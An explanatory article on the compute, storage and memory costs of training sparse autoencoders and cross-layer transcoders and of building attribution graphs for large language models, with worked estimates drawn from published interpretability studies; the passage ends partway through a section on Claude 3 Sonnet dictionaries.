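# What it costs to train sparse autoencoders and trace circuits in large language models

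## What dictionary learning and circuit tracing do, and where the money goes

Dictionary learning and circuit tracing are techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Dictionary learning trains a second network to convert a language model's internal numbers into units that people can often understand. Circuit tracing connects those units into a diagram of how the model arrived at one answer. The cost of both depends on the size of the model and how much of it the researchers want to cover. Nearly all of this work runs on GPUs. A single GPU can easily train a dictionary for one layer of a small model, but dictionaries that span every layer of a large model can require a cluster.

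One prompt illustrates the whole process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continues with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas or has only memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

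### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, splits the Dallas prompt into eleven tokens, including a marker for the start of the text. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public website for viewing such analyses, lists them. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

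Each layer of this design, the transformer, has two main parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that information about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model produces its answer. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, using simple units called neurons. Both blocks read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and here "Austin" gets the highest score. The vector that the model holds at one layer for one token is called an activation, and the methods described below all work on activations.

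A neuron in a language model usually doesn't stand for a single concept, such as Texas or capital cities. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Because most concepts are absent from most text, each one can have its own direction in the vector space, with the directions overlapping a little. The overlap causes what the paper's abstract calls "interference" between concepts, which the network then has to filter out.

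Neurons can mix concepts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

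It is still unclear how much this matters in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats a case study from the circuit-tracing literature, using a model's own neurons, and gets analogous results. It also notes that neurons tend to be harder to interpret than the units of a dictionary. If neurons are good enough for a given question, the researcher can avoid the cost of training a dictionary.

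### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common kind of dictionary. It takes in an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and tries to rebuild it from a small selection of learned directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical report on a large open set of dictionaries from Google, write it as two steps:

Encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

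Decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output is a list f(x) of M numbers, where M is much larger than n. Each number is the strength of one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary, and each latent's direction is one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its strength and adds up the results.

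In a simplified example with invented numbers, the encoder reads the activation at "Dallas" and gives 6.0 to a latent for Texas, 2.5 to a latent for large cities, and zero to all the others. The rebuilt activation is 6.0 times the Texas direction plus 2.5 times the large-city direction, plus the bias. Rebuilding a real activation takes more than two latents. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, while a penalty keeps the number of active latents down.

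A dictionary's width, M, is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number active on a token. The single-layer SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and target L0 values between 10 and 150. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. That is less than one latent in 100,000, so a program that computes with every latent does nearly all of its arithmetic on zeros.

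Many papers, including Anthropic's, call these units "features". McDougall and colleagues prefer "latents" because a learned direction is different from the concept it may represent. Training doesn't label latents with concepts such as Texas, so a person or another model has to read the text on which a latent activates and judge what it represents.

### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

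An SAE describes what the model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure, but it reads the input of an MLP block and learns to predict that block's output. When researchers replace the MLP with the transcoder and hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on a later one becomes linear. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are a set with one transcoder for each layer, each writing only to its own layer.

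A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each latent read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the Dallas study, define the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ as a sum over all the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of latent activations at layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) is the decoder that carries them to layer ℓ. The extra decoders avoid duplicate latents. Models often re-amplify the same information as it moves up the layers, and a CLT can represent it with one latent, whereas per-layer transcoders need a new one each time.

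An attribution graph is a map of one answer to one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. An edge from a source latent s to a later latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how strongly s is active and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a latent sum to its value before the activation function. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then gather latents with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

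In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Dallas" latents promote a "Texas" group, the "capital" latents promote a "say a capital" group, and both groups promote "say Austin". So the model does take the intermediate step of identifying Texas, although it also uses a shortcut.

Such a graph is a hypothesis, because it describes the transcoders more directly than the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. Error nodes make up the difference for a given prompt but don't explain it. Researchers therefore test the graph by intervening on the original model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) did this on Gemma 2 2B with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this work. They multiplied the "Texas" latents by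 −4 and set the "California" latents, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" dropped from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely next token at 30%.

The Dallas prompt is a somewhat favourable example. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a 2025 review written with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath call these graphs "execution traces", which show how the model got from Dallas to Austin but don't directly show how it stores facts about capitals in general. A budget for findings should allow for several graphs per finding.

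### The five stages of the work

A full project has five stages, and each leans on a different resource.

1. Run the model and collect activations. The team feeds the model a large body of text and copies out its activations at the chosen layers. This takes GPU time for the forward passes, but storage usually runs short first, along with the bandwidth to fill it.

2. Train the dictionary. Compute dominates here. Templeton and colleagues note that it grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, other settings being equal. GPU memory limits how wide the dictionary can be, and a CLT, which needs decoders for every pair of layers, presses much harder on memory and on the network between GPUs.

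3. Label the latents. Software runs the dictionary over a text collection, saves the passages that activate each latent most strongly, and asks a language model to describe what they share. With millions of latents, the main expense is those language-model calls. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, but people can only label the few latents that turn up in a graph they care about.

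4. Build a graph for a prompt. The program runs one backward pass through the model for each latent or output it wants to explain, and these passes dominate the GPU time. The work grows with the number of active latents, and so with the length of the prompt. Memory sets a floor: Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB on the GPU for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for the larger models their library supports.

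5. Read and test the graph. A researcher groups latents, proposes a mechanism and runs interventions like the Texas-to-California swap. Each test needs little computation. The scarce resource is the researcher's time, and Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual".

Automation may shrink the last stage. The language-model pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) recovered a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that ask for the capital of a state or country. That circuit is among the best studied in the field, so the result is weaker evidence about prompts whose mechanism is still unknown.

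The first three stages are paid for once per model, while producing and interpreting graphs adds a cost for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues justify the expense of a CLT by arguing that it is shared across many later investigations. A group that downloads somebody else's dictionary can start at the fourth stage.

### Units of cost

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Passing a vector through a matrix takes about two FLOP per weight, one to multiply and one to add. FLOP measure work, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second.

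An H100 hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that peaks at roughly 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real programs fall short of the peak because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. At 50% efficiency the conversion is:

0.5 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds = 1.8e18 FLOP per H100 hour

Ameisen and colleagues also assume 50% utilization when they convert a training run of 3.8e20 FLOP into roughly 210 H100 hours. This is a reasonable middle value, since the review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors lists 40% to 65% in a benchmark on four older GPUs, depending on how the program divided the work and which activation function it used. A faster chip reduces the number of hours but not the number of FLOP.

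The example for the other units is a small model whose activations have 2,000 numbers of two bytes each. The figures here are estimates from those round inputs.

- GPU memory is the fast working memory on the chip, 80 GB on a standard H100. An SAE with 1 million latents has 2 × 2,000 × 1 million = 4 billion weights, which fill 8 GB. Training takes several times as much, because the optimiser (the routine that updates the weights) keeps its own running statistics on each one.
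- Storage is disk space. Activations from one layer for 1 billion tokens fill 1 billion × 4,000 bytes = 4 TB.
- Network bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between machines, or between a machine and its storage. At 1 GB per second, those 4 TB take about 67 minutes to read. If the GPUs have to wait for them, the project pays for idle chips.

### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

Researchers now apply dictionary learning to much larger models than in its early demonstrations. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block. By 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire had trained SAEs on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). In February 2026 Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reported an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire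 collected the activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer in an overnight run.

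## Collecting, shuffling and storing activations

The activations Goodfire collected from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 TB on disk. A token is a few bytes of text, but its activation at each layer is thousands of numbers long.

### The storage formula

The raw size of an activation dataset is the product of five quantities:

bytes = tokens × layers × vectors per layer × hidden size × bytes per number

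The hidden size is the length of one activation vector. An SAE needs one vector per layer, while a transcoder needs two, the MLP block's input and output. Most teams store each number in two bytes, but some use four.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, lists a hidden size of 7,168 and 61 layers for Kimi K2.7-Code, a later model in the same family. With that hidden size, Goodfire's run comes to:

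3 billion × 1 × 1 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 43 TB

Goodfire reports 33 TB after compression, about 23% less than the uncompressed size, or 11,000 bytes per token instead of 14,336. By the same formula, all 61 layers would take up 2.6 PB before compression, and a CLT would need twice that.

### Why an ordinary hook fails

On a small model, a researcher can attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes, and save the layer's output. This is far too slow for Kimi. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which is a program that runs a model for many users at once. Inference servers are fast because they rearrange the work, but this causes several problems for a simple hook.

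- With continuous batching, the server merges requests as they arrive and joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long block. The hook gets rows of numbers with no record of which document each row belongs to.
- Chunked prefill cuts a long document into pieces and runs them in separate forward passes, so its activations arrive in several batches.
- Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across GPUs, eight of them in Goodfire's setup. Depending on where the hooks sit, they collect either eight fragments that still need joining or eight copies of the same vector.
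- CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server replays to save time. A hook that decides during the run whether to save something doesn't fit easily into a fixed recording.

Goodfire avoided the last two problems. It captured the residual stream just after the MLP block's output is added, where the GPUs have already combined their results, so it could read one complete copy without extra code. It also did not use CUDA graphs, which mainly help during text generation.

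Collecting activations from existing text requires only prefill, the phase of serving in which the model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, whereas in decode, the model generates one token at a time and the GPU spends most of its time fetching data from memory. If researchers want activations from the model's own reasoning, they can generate the transcripts first and feed them back in as prompts. This gives the same vectors as the original generation, apart from rounding, because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

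### Moving activations off the GPU

If the model has to wait while each activation travels to main memory and then to disk, throughput collapses. Goodfire's pipeline separates the copying from the forward pass:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a reserved buffer in its own memory. This is quick, and the forward pass carries on.
2. The program adds a small record to a queue. It holds the location of the copy, the origin of the tokens and a marker that shows when the copy is complete.
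3. A separate CPU thread waits for the marker and moves the data to pinned memory, a part of main memory that the GPU can transfer to directly.
4. Another thread cuts the batch back into documents, labels each piece with its position, compresses it and writes it to disk.

One node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way. Goodfire ran ten nodes:

3 billion ÷ (10 × 14,000 per second) ≈ 21,400 seconds, or about 6 hours

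10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU hours

Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, or up to 13,000 GPU hours. Further reductions in GPU time may be possible. SemiAnalysis lists 32 billion active parameters per token for the K2 family, so the forward passes need about 2 × 32 billion parameters × 3 billion tokens = 1.9e20 FLOP, or 107 H100 hours at 50% efficiency. If Goodfire's GPUs were H100s, they ran at about 11% of their peak.

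Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much time the copying itself adds. Their open-source library, DMI-Lib, uses a similar design, with a buffer on the GPU and a background thread that empties it. They ran three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on an H100 and captured seven vectors per layer. DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, compared with 34% to 60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) introduced a plug-in for vLLM, the other leading open-source server. The plug-in stops the model for every copy. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM took 10 to 15 times as long to return a first token with the plug-in as without it, even at one request per second.

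Those low overheads come from runs that included decode, but dictionary training uses only prefill, which produces activations much faster. In a prefill-only test, DMI-Lib's overhead was 13% to 32% with a small set of hooks. With all 325 hooks on, the run took about seven to eight times as long, because the GPU produced activations faster than the PCIe link could transfer them to the rest of the machine. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Goodfire collected about 200 MB per second on each node from a single layer. At the same speed, all 61 layers would produce 12 GB per second, so a team that wants every layer should expect the link or the disks to limit how fast it can collect activations.

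Fewer teams now need to modify a server themselves. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes a feature built into vLLM from version 0.18.0. It stores activations in the same memory system the server uses for attention, so it handles batching and chunked prefill automatically. It saves activations only for the prompt's tokens, which suits dictionary training, but its first version blocked the server while writing to disk. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source plug-in from the UK government, ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM when capturing one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. That was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face Transformers library. The plug-in also runs on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

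### Why and how to shuffle

Activations come out of the model in reading order. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, language and style, so their activations are similar, and a training batch from only a few documents would skew the dictionary towards their topics. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives training instability as the reason to mix tokens from different documents.

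Shuffling is easy if the data fits in memory. Jane Street's *How to shuffle a big dataset* describes the textbook method, which goes through the list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one at or after its position. No ordinary machine can hold 43 TB of activations in memory, so a full shuffle takes multiple passes over the disk. In the first pass, the program reads the data in order and adds each activation to a randomly chosen pile. With 100 piles, each holds about 430 GB. In the second pass, a server with enough memory loads one pile at a time, shuffles it and writes it back to disk. If the piles are too large for memory, another pass can split them further.

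Many machines can share this work. Each one scatters its own part of the dataset in the first pass and takes a different set of piles in the second. Every pass reads and writes the whole dataset, so two passes over 43 TB move 172 TB. At a combined 10 GB per second, that takes nearly five hours, almost as long as Goodfire's collection run. The GPUs may also have to wait for the shuffle to finish. *Exoshuffle* (2022) notes that Hadoop and Spark, two common systems for processing large datasets, don't release any output until then.

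A partial shuffle needs far fewer resources. For *Gemma Scope*, the first version of Google's open set of dictionaries, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not significantly improve results, but didn't check this systematically. The text-detector team also used an in-memory buffer of a million tokens and found the result reasonably uniform.

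Even a buffer takes a lot of memory when training CLTs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. By the storage formula, one token takes 590 kB, so their buffer of 163,840 tokens took about 97 GB. To get a good mix from so few tokens, they kept at most 512 random tokens from each document, so a full buffer held tokens from at least 320 documents.

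Shuffling may not matter much. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranked it last of five training choices, with the comment "not important?". That ranking came from a one-layer model, where activations carry less information about the surrounding text, so it is weak evidence about large models. Shuffling in a memory buffer takes few resources, so there is little reason to leave it out, but there is also little evidence to justify making several passes over tens of terabytes.

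### Storing activations or recomputing them

A team can avoid most of the storage by running the language model alongside the dictionary and discarding each activation after use. The price is another forward pass every time it needs the same activation again. Suppose that computing one activation takes time g, writing it to disk takes w and reading it back takes r. For n uses, recomputing takes n × g, while storing takes g + w + n × r. The two are equal at

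n = (g + w) ÷ (g − r)

If writing activations takes as long as computing them and reading takes a tenth as long, storage breaks even at 2.2 uses, so it is faster than recomputing from the third use. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) measured these speeds in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs. They found that reading from disk was the fastest way to supply activations, and that storage broke even sooner when more machines wrote the copy in parallel. They plot the break-even points but give no number in the text, and describe the initial overhead as "quickly amortized". Extra machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total GPU hours.

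Stored activations are mostly reused to train several dictionaries with different widths or sparsity levels, or to go through the data more than once. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations for this reason. They calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general.

Whether it is cheaper to store activations or recompute them depends heavily on the price of disk space. In one example, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 110 TB, at four bytes per number. One forward pass over the same text needs about 1.4e20 FLOP, or 80 H100 hours. At assumed prices of $2 per H100 hour and $20 per terabyte per month, recomputing costs $160 per training run, while storage costs $2,200 a month. A team that rents everything would need about 14 training runs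 in a month before storage paid off. A lab with its own hard drives pays much less for space, so storing activations can be cheaper for it.

Storing activations becomes more attractive as models grow, at least for a single layer, because compute per token rises with the number of active parameters, while the space for one layer rises only with the hidden size. At the same assumed prices, storing Goodfire's 33 TB for a month costs $660 and repeating the collection run costs $960, so storage is cheaper if the activations are reused even once within the month.

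For a CLT on a mid-sized model, recomputing activations can be cheaper than storing them. Zhuo and colleagues trained each CLT on 3.2 billion tokens and recomputed all the activations, which would have filled 1.9 PB if stored. A project can also use one forward pass to train several dictionaries without storing anything. The text-detector team did this by training the SAEs for all its chosen layers at the same time.

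Stored activations also have to reach the GPUs fast, because an SAE is a shallow network that finishes each training step quickly. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep up with training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives a similar figure of well over 1 GB per second for a node of eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Fetching scattered activations one by one would be too slow, so that project shuffled its data on disk beforehand. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the load with shared servers, each of which read its slice of the data once and passed it to many training jobs.

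### What compression saves

Draye and colleagues compress activations in two steps. They first convert each number to int8, a one-byte integer, using one scale factor per layer. They then apply zstd, a general-purpose lossless compression program that shortens frequent patterns. Together these steps reduce storage by a factor of up to 3.6, but rounding to int8 introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

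How much the compression error matters depends on what the percentage measures. If it compares the length of the error with the length of the activation, the squared error is about 1.6%, which is small compared with the quarter of the variance that their CLT on Llama 3.2 1B leaves unexplained. If it is a share of the variance, the compression error is half as large as the CLT's own. They don't compare CLTs trained with and without compression, so a team should try both on a small dictionary first.

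Their storage figures for the same CLT are also inconsistent. They report that compression reduced the activations for 300 million tokens from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. That is a factor of five, more than the 3.6 they give as the maximum. The starting figure is doubtful too. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a hidden size of 2,048, and a CLT needs two vectors per layer:

300 million × 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 39 TB

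| | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Draye and colleagues | about 20 TB | about 4 TB |
| Formula, one vector per layer, saving 3.6 times | 20 TB | 5.5 TB |
| Formula, two vectors per layer, saving 3.6 times | 39 TB | 11 TB |

Counting only one of the two vectors should give 5.5 TB, so it doesn't explain the 20 TB figure. For planning a similar run, 11 TB is the safer number.

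### Replaying a smaller store

The largest saving comes from collecting fewer activations and training on them repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with about 16,000 to 128,000 latents. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of unique activations. Quality rose quickly with that number and then levelled off. At that point they could replay the stored set 8 to 64 times and stay within 0.005 of the best explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces).

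Their narrowest SAE, trained on 1.28 billion tokens, needed only 20 million unique activations. This reduced storage from 9.54 TiB to 152.6 GiB and cut the number of tokens the language model had to process by a factor of 64. The widest SAE needed 160 million unique activations, or 1.19 TiB. Both needed about 1,200 unique activations per latent.

Wider dictionaries need more varied activations because some of their latents stand for rare concepts, and replaying stored activations can't add a concept that the stored set lacks. If a concept appears on average once in 10 million tokens and its appearances are independent, the chance that a stored set doesn't contain it is about 14% for 20 million tokens and close to zero for 160 million.

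The savings depend on how much quality a team is willing to lose. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required store for three of the four widths at a budget of 640 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues trained only once per setting in the main experiment, and they didn't test CLTs, where the savings would be largest. If each layer of a CLT also needed 1,200 activations per latent, the Llama 3.2 1B run, with 65,536 latents per layer, would need about 80 million unique tokens instead of 300 million. Its raw storage would then fall from 39 TB to about 10 TB, with no loss from rounding.

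## Training one dictionary: compute, memory and the size it needs

Replaying a small store of activations saves disk space and forward passes, but the dictionary still has to train on the same number of tokens. The compute needed for training depends on that number, the model's hidden size and the dictionary's width. Width is the hardest of these to choose, because nobody knows how many concepts a large model represents.

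### The dense cost formula

An SAE's encoder and decoder each hold width × hidden size weights, and the biases add very little, so:

parameters ≈ 2 × width × hidden size

A simple training program computes with every latent, including the ones at zero. It needs six matrix multiplications. Two of them run the encoder and the decoder forwards. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Two of these find the changes to the encoder's and decoder's weights, one carries the error from the output back to the latents, and one carries it on to the encoder's input, where many SAEs subtract a trainable bias. Each multiplication takes two FLOP per weight for every token, and each matrix holds half the parameters, so the total is:

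training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This is the dense cost. Sparse kernels, which compute only with the active latents, avoid much of it.

Kimi's hidden size of 7,168 makes a useful example. An SAE with 1 million latents, trained on as many tokens as Goodfire collected, would need:

2 × 1 million × 7,168 = 14.3 billion parameters

6 × 14.3 billion × 3 billion tokens = 2.6e20 FLOP, or about 140 H100 hours

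Goodfire used 480 GPU hours to collect activations, more than it would take to train a dictionary of this size.

OpenAI has trained a much larger one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's hidden size, but at 7,168 the cost would be:

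2 × 16 million × 7,168 = 229 billion parameters

6 × 229 billion × 40 billion tokens = 5.5e22 FLOP, or about 31,000 H100 hours

At the assumed price of $2 per H100 hour, the smaller dictionary costs about $280 and the larger one about $62,000.

Those prices cover one successful run, but a team usually needs trial runs to find a good learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). Trials at full width would multiply the cost, so Gao and colleagues ran them on small dictionaries and extrapolated. They found that the largest learning rate that still works is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needs a learning rate about a quarter as large.

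### Memory

Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running statistics for every weight. If the weight, its gradient (the direction in which it should change) and the two statistics each take four bytes, training needs 16 bytes per parameter:

| Width | Parameters | Weights, gradients and Adam statistics | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14.3 billion | 229 GB | 3 |
| 16 million | 229 billion | 3.7 TB | 46 |

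A single H100 could do the arithmetic for the smaller dictionary in about six days, but it couldn't hold the training state without low-precision training or some other way of saving memory.

These figures leave out the encoder's raw output, which has one number per latent for each token in the training batch. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, because large batches let many GPUs share the work efficiently. With 1 million latents and two bytes per number, the raw output for such a batch would fill 262 GB, more than the weights and the optimiser's statistics together. At 4,096 tokens, a batch size common in earlier work, it would fill 8 GB.

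### What more compute buys

To find out how much compute a good dictionary needs, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with many different budgets at one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They divided the squared reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is therefore a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 is no better than the guess. The lowest error at each budget followed a simple law, which Gao and colleagues give as:

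L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

Here C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4. The 0.09 is irreducible error, which would remain however much compute the team spent. The second term is the reducible part, and its exponent is very small. Halving it takes

2^(1 ÷ 0.084) ≈ 3,800 times the compute.

A team that had spent 140 H100 hours would need more than 500,000 to halve the reducible error.

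| SAE compute as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Error from the law |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 |
| All of it | 0.15 |

The experiments covered roughly the range of the first three rows. The last row extrapolates by a factor of 100,000, so it is only a rough indication. If the law held that far, training a dictionary for a single layer with as much compute as GPT-4 took would still leave 15% of the variance unexplained.

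Gao and colleagues call this way of setting a budget "arguably unprincipled". A lower prediction error is a real gain for a language model, because people use it for its predictions. But people use an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of training them. A wider dictionary can also lower the error without being more informative, because it has more directions to choose from. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything, by keeping a separate latent for each activation.

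### Laws for width and tokens

They therefore also trained dictionaries to convergence, the point at which further training barely helps. The error then depends on the width M and on k, the number of active latents per token:

L(M, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential is the reducible error. For a fixed k, it falls as a power of the width M, and it falls faster when more latents are active. The second is the irreducible error, which doesn't depend on the width. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as M^0.65. Compute is proportional to width times tokens, so it grows as M^1.65, and doubling the width multiplies it by about 3.1.

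The table applies these laws to three values of k:

| Active latents | Width exponent | Irreducible error | Width needed to halve the reducible error | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 71 times | 1,100 times |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 46 times | 550 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 23 times | 180 times |

With 32 active latents, going from 1 million latents to 16 million takes about 97 times as much compute and lowers the predicted error from 0.36 to 0.30. Increasing the number of active latents reduces error more for the added compute, but makes each activation harder to interpret.

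The compute law gives an irreducible error of 0.09, while the width law gives about twice that for any k in the table. Both values are extrapolations well beyond the experiments, so neither is a reliable limit on what a very large dictionary could achieve. The 16-million-latent SAE doesn't resolve the difference, because OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train it to convergence.

The law for tokens can't hold indefinitely either. Gao and colleagues point out that if tokens grow more slowly than width, the average latent gets fewer and fewer examples to learn from. Later evidence better fits a rule in which tokens grow in proportion to width. The SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B needed about the same number of unique activations per latent at their narrowest and widest settings. Under this rule, compute grows with the square of the width.

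Other work finds similarly slow improvement with width. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports width exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 for SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, where one vector represents a whole text. The exponents are again higher when more latents are active.

The exponent also changes from layer to layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 of Google's published SAEs. The exponent was high near the input, dipped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. OpenAI's layer may therefore be one where extra width reduces error more than usual. Even a small drop in the exponent, from 0.18 to 0.15, raises the width needed to halve the reducible error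 from 46 times the original to about 100 times.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the activations, because a few straight directions are a poor fit for activations that lie on a curved surface. In their tests on 150 artificial datasets, the number of independent ways the data could vary mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and the curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The evidence from the real models is less direct. Most layers had SAEs at only two widths, and the training budgets differed between widths, so the exponents mix the effects of width and longer training.

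### What "10% of GPT-4" measures

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of how much a dictionary's omissions affect the model. Gao and colleagues measured this effect by replacing GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted the next token only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

This measures how much the reconstruction errors harm predictions, not what share of GPT-4's concepts the dictionary contains. Because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases, a modest rise in loss can correspond to a tenfold drop in compute.

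The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the harm from the reconstruction with the harm from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing a layer damages the predictions so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. A team that sees a high "loss recovered" score should check which baseline the score is based on before deciding that a dictionary is wide enough.

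### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet allow a more direct test of width, because the team looked for specific concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer. To plan the largest run, they first trained many smaller SAEs with different widths and numbers of training steps, found the combination with the lowest training loss for each compute budget, and extrapolated the trend. As the budget grew, the best width increased somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They describe training loss as an imperfect substitute for interpretability.

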